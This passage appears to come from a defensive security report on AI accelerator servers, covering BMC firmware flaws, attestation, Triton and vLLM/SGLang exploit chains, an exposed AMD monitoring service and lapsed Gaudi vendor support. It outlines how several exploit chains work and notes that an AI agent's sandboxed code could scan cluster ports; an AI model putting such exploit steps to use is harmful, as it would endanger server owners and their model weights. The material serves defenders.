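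AMI's name on a supplier list doesn't prove that a server is vulnerable. SecurityWeek's list includes Dell, but Dell told customers that its servers use a Dell controller and do not have the flaw. Owners have to check each model with its manufacturer. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, the US government's record of the flaw, gives MegaRAC 12.7 and 13.5 as the first safe versions, but HPE numbers the XD670's firmware differently, with versions such as 1.17.

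AMI sent its fix to the manufacturers, which then had to build and publish their own updates. HPE released one on 20 March 2025, and Lenovo appears to have followed by 17 April. On 25 June, 97 days after HPE's release, CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until 16 July to deal with it. It was the first BMC flaw on the list. The flaw closely resembles CVE-2023-34329, which AMI fixed in 2023, but Eclypsium could not determine whether that fix was incomplete or a later change caused the new problem.

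### BMC flaws in 2026

An older weakness in IPMI, the protocol that many tools use to reach BMCs, is still common. During login, the BMC sends a value computed from the account's password to anyone who supplies a valid username. An attacker can then test password guesses against that value on their own hardware, without triggering alerts for failed logins. The weakness has been listed as CVE-2013-4786 since 2013, but no patch can remove it because it is part of the IPMI 2.0 specification.

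In May 2026, the Israeli security company Lava found 36,872 board management controllers on the public internet, of which 24,650 gave out password hashes before login, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that Lava recovered the factory passwords of two current Supermicro servers at an American GPU provider that permits such testing. Lava reported the exposure the same day, and the provider closed it.

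Each of these passwords was unique, but Supermicro's consist of only ten random capital letters. That allows 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, combinations, which eight GPUs could try in an estimated one hour. With 16 random capital letters, trying every combination would take around 35,000 years. Replacing the factory password with a longer random one is therefore an easy and effective defence against this attack, but not against flaws that bypass the password.

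HD Moore of the security company runZero presented many such bypasses in August 2026. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports 123 confirmed vulnerabilities across eight vendors, most of them still without patches. On the internal networks Moore sampled, the new flaws raised the share of BMCs that attackers could enter without cracking a password from about 12% to about a third. The sample comes from runZero's customers, so the share elsewhere may differ.

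runZero names MegaRAC and the open-source OpenBMC among the affected software. Supermicro's newest servers and NVIDIA's BlueField network processors use OpenBMC, as do Intel and Google. In one of its flaws, an attacker can make the BMC check a login against a default key in the public source code instead of the user's password. todb (2026), in *Lights Out*, a post on runZero's website, announced the disclosure of critical OpenBMC flaws on 15 September. For MegaRAC, owners may have to wait longer. AMI's *Security Audit Reported Vulnerabilities* (2026), dated 8 September, lists a single flaw, and it is in AMI's boot firmware.

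Until fixes arrive, network isolation is the main defence. The BMC should have its own port and a separate management network that ordinary servers and staff computers can't reach. Sharing a port with the host is risky because the BMC may request an address on the production network after a configuration reset. Administrators can also turn off IPMI where Redfish does the same job, and disable KCS if no monitoring tool needs it.

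### Signed boot and rollback protection

Signed boot is supposed to stop an intruder from installing altered firmware. Gupta (2025) describes the usual chain, in which the chip starts from code in read-only memory that nobody can change after manufacture. A hash (fingerprint) of the vendor's public key is stored in fuses, which are one-way switches on the chip. The read-only code uses this key to check the signature on the next stage of firmware, and each stage then checks the one after it. If a check fails, the chip should stop booting.

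Signature checks alone would accept an old version with a known flaw, because the vendor signed that too. Rollback protection gives each release a security version number and stores a minimum in the chip's fuses. The chip rejects any firmware below that minimum. Nobody can reset a fuse, so raising the minimum also prevents owners from returning to an older version if the new one causes problems. Vendors therefore have a reason to raise it rarely.

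AMD's February bulletin lists the ROCm versions that contain its fixes but gives no minimum security versions, so an owner can't tell from it whether an attacker with root could load the old video firmware, which contains debug code, onto an updated MI300X. Buyers can ask every vendor which release last raised the minimum security version.

Vendors also make mistakes in the signature check. In January 2025, Supermicro fixed CVE-2024-10237, a flaw in its BMCs that let an attacker install malicious firmware. Ivanov (2025), of the firmware security company Binarly, reports that Binarly then found a way around the fix, CVE-2025-7937, and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products, CVE-2025-6198. According to The Hacker News (2025), a crafted image could direct the check to a fake table in an unsigned part of the file. CVE-2025-6198 also bypassed the BMC's root of trust, the hardware that the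 whole chain of trust is supposed to depend on.

The second fix was also incomplete. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* describes a further flaw that the fix left open, and *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) covers all three rounds. The two flaws from 2025 score only 6.6 and 6.4, probably because an attacker needs administrative access to the BMC or has to trick an administrator into installing the image. But someone who enters through a flaw like the MegaRAC bypass could use one of them to keep access after the owner closes the original route.

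### Attestation with SPDM and Caliptra

Signed boot makes the chip check its own firmware but gives the owner no evidence of the result. With attestation, the chip sends the owner a signed statement of which firmware it loaded. Many devices use a standard called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) for this. In outline, the exchange goes as follows:

1. During boot, the device computes a hash of each piece of firmware before running it and stores the results, called measurements.
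2. A verifier, which may be a program on the host, the BMC or a separate server, asks for the device's certificates and checks that they lead back to the vendor.
3. The verifier sends a random number and asks for the measurements.
4. The device signs the measurements together with the random number, using a private key that should never leave the chip. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer.
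5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values for firmware it trusts.

The last step depends on the vendor, because a hash is meaningless to an owner who doesn't know what it should be. AMD's *SPDM Attestation* shows how this can work for the MA35D, a video-processing card. The card's responses are compared with a signed file of reference measurements.

Caliptra is an open-source design for the part of a chip that does this measuring and signing. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022. A Caliptra block has its own read-only boot code and a secret unique to each chip, from which it derives the chip's identity keys. It records measurements of the firmware that the rest of the chip loads. The design lets the chip's owner require a second signature on Caliptra's firmware, so that an image with only the vendor's signature won't run. A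 company's support for the project doesn't mean that a particular accelerator contains Caliptra.

The vendors differ in how much an owner can verify.

| Vendor | What an owner can check | What to ask before buying |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Signed measurements from Hopper and later data-centre GPUs against NVIDIA's reference values, mainly with confidential computing | Whether the checks also cover the BMC and the HGX controller |
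| AMD | Installed versions against AMD's bulletins and firmware notes | Whether the Instinct model provides signed measurements, and where AMD publishes the reference values |
| Intel | Signed boot measurements and a certificate, which Gaudi's Linux driver has an ioctl to request | Whether Intel supplies reference values for every firmware release |
| Qualcomm | The firmware files that the host supplies at each start | Whether the card can prove which of them it is running |
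| Tenstorrent | The source code of much of the firmware | Whether the card can prove which build it is running |

NVIDIA's tools are the most complete of these for a customer without special access to the vendor. Tenstorrent's openness lets an owner look for flaws in the code, but the code doesn't show what a given card has in its flash. An unsigned version number from the card is useful for an inventory, but compromised firmware can report any number.

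Even a perfect attestation proves only that the firmware is the vendor's. AMD's video firmware with the active debug code was AMD's own release and would have passed. NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop computer had a critical flaw in SROOT, part of its firmware, that let privileged users reach protected areas of the chip, according to another notice from the UAE Cyber Security Council. The verifier therefore needs a list of signed versions to reject, and someone has to update it after each bulletin.

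Measurements also describe the firmware as it was when it loaded. An attacker who later takes over the running security processor with a malformed command leaves the recorded hashes unchanged, so a new report would still look correct. Cutting the power removes malicious code that exists only in the chip's memory, but the attacker can exploit the same flaw again until the owner installs firmware that fixes it.

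## Inference servers and monitoring agents

The driver, firmware and container flaws described so far mostly help an attacker who can already run code on the server. An attacker with only network access has to start with a program that accepts connections. Accelerator servers usually run two kinds of such programs: inference servers, which hold the model weights and answer users' requests, and monitoring agents, which report readings such as temperature and power use.

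A flaw that lets an attacker run code inside an inference server exposes the model weights even if the driver has no flaws, because the server's account can read the model files. Defences lower in the stack, such as the IOMMU and signed boot, don't prevent a program from reading files its account is allowed to read.

### The Triton flaws of 2025

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server is an open-source program that runs models from many machine-learning frameworks. It passes each request to a backend, the component that handles a particular framework. The Python backend consists of one process that receives requests and another that loads and runs the model. The two processes exchange data through shared memory, a region of host memory that a program can open if it knows the region's name.

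Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how an attacker without a password could combine three flaws to take over the server:

1. **Learning the name.** An oversized request made the backend return an error message that included the full name of its private memory region.
2. **Opening the region.** Triton lets clients name a shared memory region for their inputs and outputs, which avoids sending large arrays over the network. It did not check whether the region belonged to the client. An attacker could therefore register the private region, then read and change it through ordinary inference requests.
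3. **Taking control.** The region holds pointers and the messages that the two processes send each other. By altering these, an attacker could eventually run their own code. Wiz kept the details of this stage to itself.

The first flaw reveals only a name, so an administrator who saw that flaw alone might reasonably have put off fixing it. Sites without Python models could also be exposed, because several other backends use the Python backend internally.

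Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025. NVIDIA fixed them 81 days later, on 4 August, in version 25.07, and Wiz published its account the same day. Administrators have to upgrade both Triton and its Python backend. SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models* reports that NVIDIA patched more than a dozen Triton flaws together. Dataconomy's *Wiz finds exploit chain in Nvidia AI inference software* (2025) reports that Wiz knew of no attacks using the three flaws, but only a day had passed since they became public.

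How urgent such a flaw is depends on who can reach the server. In May 2026 NVIDIA released fixes for its drivers and more fixes for Triton and for TensorRT-LLM, its software for running language models. OSG (2026) told its members that the Linux driver flaws seemed the most relevant. That makes sense for research institutions that run other people's jobs on shared GPUs, because the people submitting jobs can already call the driver. A company that runs only its own model but accepts requests from the internet should usually fix the inference server first.

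### Unsafe messages between processes

The processes that share a large model send each other Python objects. The sender turns each object into bytes and the receiver rebuilds it, which is called deserialisation. Python's built-in format for this, pickle, is convenient but unsafe for messages from untrusted senders. A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can call any function, including one that runs a command on the server. The command runs while the message loads, before the program can inspect the rebuilt object.

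In 2024 the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted pickles over the network without authentication. It received them through ZeroMQ, a messaging library with a function that loads pickles automatically. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* reports nearly identical code in several other inference servers. Developers had copied it from one project to the next, and the vulnerable file in SGLang, another popular inference server, begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM".

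| Project | Identifier | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default in May 2025 |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that the sender knows a secret key in May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with a format called msgpack in June 2025 |
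| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | None | No fix |

JSON and msgpack carry only data, so switching to them removes the flaw. NVIDIA's key check blocks anyone without the key, but an attacker who takes over one server in a cluster may find the key there and use it to attack the others.

Scanners can also miss the copies because they match a CVE to a product name. A scanner that lists CVE-2025-30165 as a vLLM flaw would not have reported the same code in SGLang. Severity scores were also unreliable, as The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives both 6.3 and 9.3 for Meta's flaw.

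SGLang had the problem again in 2026. Orca Security's *SGLang LLM framework RCE vulnerabilities* describes two flaws, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, that let anyone who can reach a certain port run code on the server. Both have a severity score of 9.8. In the first, another service starts alongside the web interface, by default on the next port number, and listens on every network interface. SGLang had a setting for this service's address, but the code did not use it. A password on the web interface would not have protected this port.

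Neither flaw affects a default installation that serves only text. The first needs SGLang's image and video generation features, and the second needs an option that splits a model's work between separate processes. Orca reported the problem on 4 February 2026, and the American coordination centre CERT/CC contacted the maintainers several times but got no answer. There was no official fix when Orca published its findings.

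CERT/CC wrote its own patch, which stops remote attacks by making the first service listen only on the local machine. The patch also switches to msgpack but falls back to pickle when a message doesn't parse, so a local attacker could still exploit the flaw. Orca counted more than 20 places in SGLang that load pickles. Some don't accept messages from the network, but they could become dangerous if a developer later connects them to a network port.

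Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to inference servers in production. The count may include sockets that weren't vulnerable, since a program can use ZeroMQ without pickle.

### Late fixes for other chips

Much of an inference server's code is the same on every chip, so owners of uncommon accelerators are exposed to most of its flaws. How quickly they get the fixes depends on how the server supports their hardware. vLLM supports NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs in its main project. It supports Google's TPUs, Intel's Gaudi and Huawei's Ascend through plugins, which are separate packages that connect vLLM to the chip. Some vendors have instead maintained a fork, a modified copy of the whole program, as Intel did for Gaudi before moving to a plugin.

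The developers of a vLLM fork have to copy each security fix into it. With a plugin, an owner can in principle update vLLM separately, but plugins depend on vLLM internals that change between releases, so an update may break the server until a matching plugin appears.

A plugin can also have its own flaws. On 11 August 2026 Intel disclosed CVE-2026-27765, a failure to check input properly in the vLLM plugin for Gaudi. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-27765* (2026), an attacker with an ordinary local account could use it to deny service to others, but could not read or change data. Version 0.16.0 fixes the flaw. Intel scored it 6.8 under CVSS 4.0, higher than the flaw in Gaudi's container runtime, which is potentially more serious.

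Owners of Gaudi servers may have trouble finding security fixes in the release notes for vLLM's Gaudi plugin. The highlights for version 0.16.0 mention "Coverity fixes" (Coverity is a tool that searches code for errors) but no CVE. The notes for version 0.17.1 have a security heading with two short entries and no CVE numbers.

The delay in getting fixes from the main project is probably the greater danger. CVE-2026-22778, a critical vLLM flaw from early 2026, makes that delay measurable. It affects servers that run video models, and the attack again begins with an error message that reveals too much. Linux randomizes a program's memory addresses to make attacks harder, but an invalid image made vLLM return one of those addresses. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-22778*, this reduces the number of guesses an attacker needs from 4 billion to about eight.

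The attacker then sends a link to a malicious video, which exploits a second flaw in the libraries that decode it and runs commands on the server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) notes that vLLM requires no login by default. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the vulnerability critical because an attacker needs neither a login nor a user's help.

The flaw affects vLLM from version 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, which fixed it. GitLab's entry is dated 2 February 2026. vLLM's *Versioning Policy* gives the dates for Ascend, and its *Release Notes* give the version for Gaudi.

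| Hardware | First release that uses a fixed vLLM | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AMD and Intel GPUs | vLLM 0.14.1 itself | By 26 January 2026 |
| Ascend, release candidates | Plugin 0.14.0rc1 | 26 January 2026 |
| Ascend, final releases | Plugin 0.18.0 | After 1 April 2026 |
| Gaudi | Plugin 0.14.1 | The release notes give no date |

The Ascend plugin's final version 0.13.0 came out on 6 February, four days after GitLab's entry, and still required vLLM 0.13.0. A site that installed only final releases therefore ran an affected vLLM for at least 58 days after the critical flaw became public, unless its staff patched vLLM themselves. Owners who served video models could avoid the flaw without patching by using the release candidate, but its developers meant it for early testing.

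Another flaw soon became known in vLLM 0.14.1, the version that both the release candidate and the Gaudi plugin 0.14.1 use. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* describes how the files for two model families, NemotronVL and KimiK25, ignored a vLLM setting that stops a downloaded model from running its own Python code. The flaw remained after two earlier, incomplete fixes. A site tied to 0.14.1 could avoid it by loading those models only from sources it trusted.

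The Ascend project's policy can also give a false sense of safety. In mid-2026 it listed the plugin's branches for vLLM 0.9.1, 0.11.0 and 0.13.0 as maintained, although all three vLLM versions have the video flaw. "Maintained" means that the developers still fix the plugin, so the owner has to check vLLM separately.

For Gaudi, the delay can only be counted in versions. The plugin went from 0.21.0 to 0.24.0, then to 0.26.0 and 0.30.0, each matched to the vLLM release of the same number. If vLLM fixed a flaw in a skipped version, Gaudi owners had to wait for the next plugin release or apply the patch themselves. The plugin catches up each time, so the gap has not kept growing.

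Owners who use a vendor's prebuilt image may get fixes late even if vLLM supports their accelerator directly. Intel's *vLLM* lists a container for its GPUs that was released on 26 June 2026 with vLLM 0.21.0. By then, vLLM 0.22.0 had been out for about a month, according to the release tracker's page *pypi vllm 0.22.0*.

Version numbers can be hard to establish too. When Red Hat prepared to support Gaudi, it needed an Intel extension whose published package was out of date. According to *Onboard vllm-hpu-extension*, a ticket in Red Hat's issue tracker, the company would have to build the extension from Intel's source repository. Intel's fork required a specific commit, which a scanner that compares package versions cannot interpret.

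An inventory should therefore list the versions of both vLLM and the plugin, and someone should check both against new advisories. If no matching plugin exists yet, the owner can apply only the fix to the older vLLM or ask the vendor to do so. For the video flaw, a site could also block image and video requests before they reach vLLM.

### AMD's metrics exporter

Many monitoring agents can do more than read sensors. AMD's Device Metrics Exporter collects the temperature, power, memory use and utilisation of Instinct chips and publishes them in the format used by Prometheus, a common monitoring system. It includes a service called GPU-Agent, which other programs can call over a network.

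In May 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed that GPU-Agent, a service in its monitoring exporter, listened on port 50061 of every network interface without requiring a login. A remote attacker who could reach the port could therefore change the chip's configuration, even if the administrator had installed the exporter only to monitor temperatures. The flaw, CVE-2026-0481, affects only the exporter's Debian package, not Docker or Kubernetes installations.

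AMD scored the flaw 9.2 under CVSS 4.0. It rated the attack as easy to carry out over the network without an account, and as capable of severely reducing the availability of the exporter and other systems. AMD expects no loss of confidentiality, so the flaw should not expose the weights. The Gaudi plugin flaw also threatens only availability. It scored lower, at 6.8, because far fewer attackers could exploit it and it is not expected to damage other systems.

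AMD also rates the loss of integrity as none, which is odd for a flaw that allows unauthorised changes. The bulletin doesn't name the settings an attacker could change. Management software for accelerators can often change power limits and clock speeds, and a lower power limit would slow every request without an obvious crash. Owners could ask AMD whether the service can also change settings that affect security, such as the optional mode that stops programs from reading leftover data.

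### The firewall argument

AMD accepts that the flaw is real but says that data centres usually reduce the practical risk significantly with firewalls, restricted traffic and zero-trust segmentation, which requires explicit permission even for connections inside the network. This argument is sound for attacks from the internet, because a firewall at the edge of the network would block port 50061.

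Segmentation is much weaker against an attacker who is already inside the cluster. Suppose a cluster has 40 AMD servers with the Debian package, and an attacker uses the vLLM video flaw to run code in a container on one of them. Servers that share a large model exchange a lot of data, so administrators often let them communicate freely. The attacker can then try port 50061 on the other 39 servers, and that traffic doesn't pass through the firewall at the edge. Segmentation would stop the attack only if it also filtered individual ports between the servers.

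Another tenant, or an AI agent's code running in a sandbox with network access, could do the same. CISA assessed that attackers could automate the attack (GCVE, 2026), so a single script could disrupt the whole cluster. As of 15 May, CISA knew of no exploitation, but AMD had published its bulletin only three days earlier.

The exporter in this example lets the attacker disrupt servers they have not broken into, but it gives them no additional weights. Such disruption matters most to an organisation that depends on its models being available.

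Two employees of DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, reported the flaw. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0481* (2026), AMD reserved the identifier on 6 December 2025, 157 days before it published the bulletin. AMD fixed the exporter in version 1.4.1.2 for ROCm 7.1 and version 1.4.0.1 for ROCm 7.0. A site on an older release, such as ROCm 6.4, would have to upgrade its runtime to get the fix. For older releases, AMD recommends firewall rules or a network namespace, a Linux feature that gives a program its own network interfaces.

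AMD doesn't say whether the update adds a login or only changes the address the service listens on. If it only changes the address, any container that shares the host's network could still reach the service. The exporter also had a ZeroMQ service listening on port 6601 on every interface. AMD doesn't describe what an attacker could do with it, so owners should block that port from other machines too unless they need it.

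### What to check on other agents

Two packages of the same AMD exporter had different defaults, so a vendor's name and a version number are not enough to tell whether an agent is safe. The owner of a Gaudi, Ascend or Tenstorrent server has to check the installed agent, starting with the address it listens on. An agent that serves only programs on the same machine should use the loopback address, which other machines can't reach. One that sends readings to a central monitoring system can listen only on the management network.

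A flaw in a monitoring agent that runs as root can give an attacker control of the whole host. Linux drivers usually publish temperature and power readings as files that an ordinary account can read, so an agent that only reports them may not need root. If the vendor's package runs the agent as root, the administrator can try running it under a restricted account on a test server to see which readings disappear.

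A monitoring agent is safest when it cannot change settings. Administrators rarely change power limits, so they can log in to the server and use a command-line tool. If a central system has to change them remotely, the agent should require a certificate from every caller.

Even read-only monitoring agents need updates. The flaw in NVIDIA's exporter mentioned earlier let unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring, and without those readings, an operator may miss the rise in memory errors that reveals a Rowhammer attack.

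An administrator can check for most of the network risk by trying to connect to each agent's port from a container with no special permissions, first on the same server and then on a neighbouring one. Any connection that succeeds without a login needs a justification. The test is worth repeating after every upgrade, because a new package may restore the vendor's default address.

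## What happens when a vendor's support lags or ends

Almost every flaw described so far can be fixed by installing a newer version, but only while someone still writes the fixes. Support for an accelerator usually fades gradually rather than ending on an announced date, as a maintainer leaves or a repository stops receiving updates while the chips keep running. Intel's Gaudi is a well-documented case because much of this happened on public mailing lists.

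### Gaudi's driver loses its maintainers

The Linux MAINTAINERS file lists the people responsible for each driver, and someone who finds a flaw usually uses it to find out whom to tell. For Gaudi, it listed Oded Gabbay, who had defended the driver in the 2021 dispute and went on to maintain the whole accel subsystem.

Gabbay left Intel in 2024, and Ofir Bitton took over as maintainer of the driver, which is named habanalabs in Linux. The batch of changes that listed Bitton as maintainer also fixed a race condition in the driver's reset code. Bitton left two months after Gabbay, according to Phoronix's *Intel Gaudi 3 Linux Driver Support Expected Next Month*. He announced his departure on 29 July 2024 in *Update on habanalabs maintainer status* and named Yaron Avizrat as the next maintainer.

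In March 2025 Avizrat was still asking for someone to apply that change. Lukas Wunner, a kernel developer, applied it on 5 July 2025, 341 days after Bitton had posted it, even though another developer had asked the Gaudi team to submit it through the usual route. *MAINTAINERS: Change habanalabs maintainer* (Wunner, 2025) calls it "untenable" to keep outdated entries for a year. For most of that year, anyone who reported a flaw to the listed maintainer was writing to someone who had left the company.

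The driver's history on Radix Linux, a site that mirrors the kernel's source code, has a similar gap. The Gaudi team's changes stop on 23 June 2024 and resume on 25 September 2025, 459 days later. In between, other kernel developers made 13 changes, mostly clean-ups applied to many drivers at once.

One of the 13 was a security fix. Al Viro, who maintains the kernel's file-system layer, repaired a use-after-free in the function that shares memory buffers with other devices, the kind of sharing that had started the 2021 dispute. His fix is dated 12 July 2025, and Linus Torvalds merged it on 12 August. Having the driver in the official kernel helped, because an outsider could repair it while the vendor's team was silent. But Intel also ships its own copy of the driver, and owners who use that copy have to ask Intel whether it contains Viro's fix.

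When the Gaudi team returned in September 2025, it made 15 changes in one day. The largest added 624 lines of code for moving data directly between disks and the chip. The Gaudi driver kept a named maintainer, but HotHardware's *Intel Job Cuts Feared To Deliver A Critical Blow* reports that Intel's restructuring left its Linux driver for processor temperatures without one.

### Gaudi 3 and the archived library

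Intel announced Gaudi 3 in April 2024 and told Phoronix that the Gaudi 3 code would come with its October 2024 software release. Fudzilla's *Intel bins its open-source Gaudi user-space code* (2025) reports that Intel published it at the end of November 2025, more than a year late. For Gaudi 2, the first driver patches had appeared a month after that chip's announcement.

Intel hoped to get its Gaudi 3 driver support into Linux 6.19. Dave Airlie, who oversees the kernel's accelerator and graphics subsystems, replied that the request was late and that he had already found some messy code. Intel withdrew the request within hours. *Intel Gaudi 3 Driver Support Already Rejected For Linux 6.19*, posted by LinuxBot, relays the news from Phoronix.

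A late request can wait for the next kernel version, but the open user-space rule was a harder obstacle. Gaudi and Gaudi 2 had satisfied it with SynapseAI Core, a free library that can run code on the chips. Intel archived that library in February 2025. Slashdot's *Intel Quietly Discontinues Its Open-Source User-Space Gaudi Driver Code* quotes the notice, in which Intel says it has stopped all "maintenance, bug fixes, new releases, or updates" and no longer accepts patches. Anyone who still needs the library has to maintain their own copy.

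The press reported this only in December 2025, ten months later, after someone raised it on the kernel mailing list as an obstacle to Gaudi 3. If many outsiders had been using the library to test the driver, someone would probably have complained sooner. Intel still ships a closed library that does the same work, so customers' models kept running. The loss affects anyone who wants to check how a program's request becomes a command for the chip.

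### Whether the accel subsystem was orphaned

In the same month, kernel developers asked whether anyone was still maintaining accel as a whole. Stephen Rothwell maintains linux-next, which combines the changes planned for the next kernel so that people can test them together. On 15 December 2025 he listed source trees he would drop because nobody had updated them for more than a year, including the accel tree, which had last changed in May 2024.

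On 19 December, Kozlowski (2025) asked in *Re: linux-next: trees being removed* whether to mark Linux's accel subsystem as orphaned. He soon added that developers were still sending changes for individual accel drivers through drm-misc, a tree shared with graphics drivers. In *accel: MAINTAINERS: Mark the subsystem as Odd Fixes* (2025), he then proposed the label "Odd Fixes", for code that gets occasional repairs but little regular attention. Alex Deucher of AMD suggested folding accel into the graphics subsystem's MAINTAINERS entry instead. Jeff Hugo of Qualcomm agreed, pointed out that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm were all still active, and offered to take over if necessary.

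Work on accel continued in 2026, whatever label the file ended up with. In April, the maintainer of Intel's driver for the AI processors in laptops gave notice, and a colleague approved the handover five minutes later (Falkowski, 2026, *MAINTAINERS: accel/ivpu*). Airlie's summary of changes for Linux 7.3, in *History log of /linux/drivers/gpu/drm/Makefile*, includes August entries for accelerator drivers from AMD, Arm and Rockchip.

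The summary has no entry for Gaudi. Such a summary can omit small fixes but would normally include support for a new chip. The Gaudi driver's history up to late February 2026 has no Gaudi 3 support either, only mechanical edits that kernel developers made across many drivers. Someone could have added the chip in the months between, so this isn't proof. Owners of Gaudi 3 should assume that their driver has to come from Intel until they have checked their own kernel.

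### What Intel still ships for Gaudi

Intel still releases Gaudi drivers, libraries and container images outside the official kernel, and the vLLM release notes for Gaudi go up to version 1.24.2. Version 1.24.0 included the fix for the container runtime flaw of August 2026. Intel has also started signing some of its release files so customers can check where they came from.

According to the same notes, several of Intel's current images contain a version of Setuptools, a Python packaging tool, with a known flaw (CVE-2026-59890). The flaw can cause a published package to include files that the developer meant to leave out. The risk is small for a server that only runs models, because it doesn't publish packages. But a scanner will still report the flaw on every such image, and someone has to decide what to do.

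Intel's *Support Matrix v1.21.2* requires the driver on the host to be at least as new as the container image. An owner who needs a fix in a new image may therefore have to update the kernel driver on every server first, which means stopping the models that run there. Updating the images first could leave a cluster running a combination of driver and image versions that Intel hasn't tested.

It is less clear how long this support will last. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that Intel was still shipping Gaudi 3 in early 2026 but had cancelled the commercial release of its planned successor, Falcon Shores. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* (2026) reports that Intel's next data centre accelerator, Crescent Island, uses the software Intel built for its Xe graphics chips. Intel's engineers will probably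 spend more of their time on that software as customers move to the new chip. A Gaudi owner can ask Intel for separate written end dates for security fixes to the driver, firmware and container images.

### A flaw that Intel will not fix

Intel AI Containers was a collection of ready-made container images for AI software. On 11 August 2026, the day it disclosed the two Gaudi flaws described earlier, Intel (2026) also disclosed a flaw in this collection, CVE-2026-20903. Intel had discontinued the product and said it would not release a fix. It advised customers to uninstall the product or stop using it as soon as possible.

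The flaw could let an attacker gain higher privileges on the machine. Its CVSS 4.0 score is only 5.4, mainly because an attack requires an already privileged account and passive interaction from another user. On most servers, fixing something else first would be reasonable. But no patch will ever arrive, so the machine stays exposed until the owner removes the software.

Intel's advisory could also mislead a scanner. Its description of the flaw mentions versions "before version v0.4.0", which normally means that 0.4.0 is safe, but its list of affected products includes all versions. A scanner that relies on the description would not flag an installation of 0.4.0.

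Uninstalling may take more work than the advisory suggests. If a team built its own image on one of Intel's, that image still contains Intel's files but has a different name. The owner has to search the organisation's image registry for images built on Intel's, rebuild them on a supported base and delete the old copies.

Companies usually wait for a fix before they disclose a flaw, as Intel says in the same advisory. Disclosing it earlier tells attackers about a flaw that defenders can't yet patch. But for a discontinued product, waiting would have meant never disclosing the flaw, and customers would have kept the software without knowing about it.

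### AMD's fixes before disclosure

AMD usually does the reverse, often shipping a fix long before it mentions the flaw. Its bulletin of 10 February 2026 gives a release date for each fix on its Instinct accelerators, so the delays are easy to calculate. The last column of the table shows how many of the flaws listed in the bulletin remain on an MI300X with that row's version of ROCm.

| ROCm version | Released | Days before the bulletin | Flaws left on an MI300X |
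|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 2 August 2024 | 557 | 3 |
| 6.2.4 | 6 November 2024 | 461 | 2 |
| 6.4 | 11 April 2025 | 305 | 1 |
| 6.4.2 | 21 July 2025 | 204 | 0 |

The 557-day delay applies to two of the security processor flaws, and the 461-day delay applies to the debug code in the video firmware. An MI300X with a version older than 6.2 had all five flaws that apply to it.

As with AMD's driver flaws, the delay in publishing protected customers who upgraded promptly. AMD's own staff found the firmware flaws, so no outside researcher was waiting to publish them. If AMD had published the flaws on the day of each release, everyone who needed a few weeks to test ROCm would have been exposed in the meantime.

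Customers who delayed upgrading fared worse. A new ROCm version can break a working installation, so a site whose cluster ran well on ROCm 6.1 had good reason not to upgrade. Before February 2026, only one of the five flaws was public, a null-pointer crash in the compute driver that the Linux kernel project had published in April 2025. AMD's bulletin then disclosed the other four at once, and the site had to upgrade quickly across several versions.

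Silence about a security fix also gives little protection against a capable attacker. Anyone can download two consecutive releases and compare the firmware files. Working out what a change in closed firmware means takes skill and time, but it is easier than searching the whole file for an unknown flaw. A state agency could do this within weeks of a release and then attack any customer who had not upgraded.

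A delay of a month or two therefore seems easier to defend than one of 18 months. AMD could also announce that a release contains security fixes without describing them, which would give cautious customers a reason to upgrade and reveal fairly little to attackers. Until vendors do this, owners can treat every release as a security release and limit how far they fall behind. A site that installed each ROCm version within 90 days of its release would have had all five fixes by 19 October 2025, 114 days before the bulletin.

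AMD's bulletin lists "No planned fix" for the two security processor flaws from 2023 on the Radeon VII and Radeon PRO VII, because a fix might make these cards unstable. Neither is an Instinct accelerator, but the Instinct MI50, an older data-centre card, uses the same generation of chip as the Radeon VII. The bulletin doesn't list the MI50, so its owners can't tell whether AMD checked the card and found it safe or no longer checks it. Owners of the MI100 have to ask AMD's engineers.

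A lack of vendor support matters most to organisations that buy old accelerators because they are cheap. A second-hand card may work perfectly and still have firmware flaws that nobody will fix. Owners can reserve such cards for work that involves no private weights and assign each card to only one tenant.

### Who supplies the fix

Organisations usually buy accelerators inside a server from another company, such as Dell or HPE. Dell doesn't provide all the updates for Intel's Gaudi accelerators, though buyers may expect it to. Dell's *DSA-2025-417* (4 December 2025) covers CVE-2025-27249, a flaw in Intel's Gaudi software that affects two PowerEdge server models. The notice lists driver version 1.21.0 as the fix and links to Dell's download pages. However, Dell says in a note that it provides no driver updates for Intel GPUs, and it directs customers to Intel's website.

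The notice's title uses the phrase "Intel GPU Vulnerability", although Gaudi is not a GPU. Someone who searched Dell's titles for "Gaudi" would miss it. An administrator who followed the table's link and found no new driver might also conclude that none existed.

The owner of a Dell server with Intel Gaudi cards has to get updates for the BMC firmware from Dell, the Gaudi driver from Intel, the Linux kernel from a distributor such as Red Hat or Canonical, and vLLM from its developers. Each publishes on its own schedule, and none can tell whether the versions on a particular server work together. A support contract with the server's manufacturer may cover a broken Gaudi card but not a flaw in its driver. Before signing, buyers should list every component and its supplier.

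### How the vendors compare

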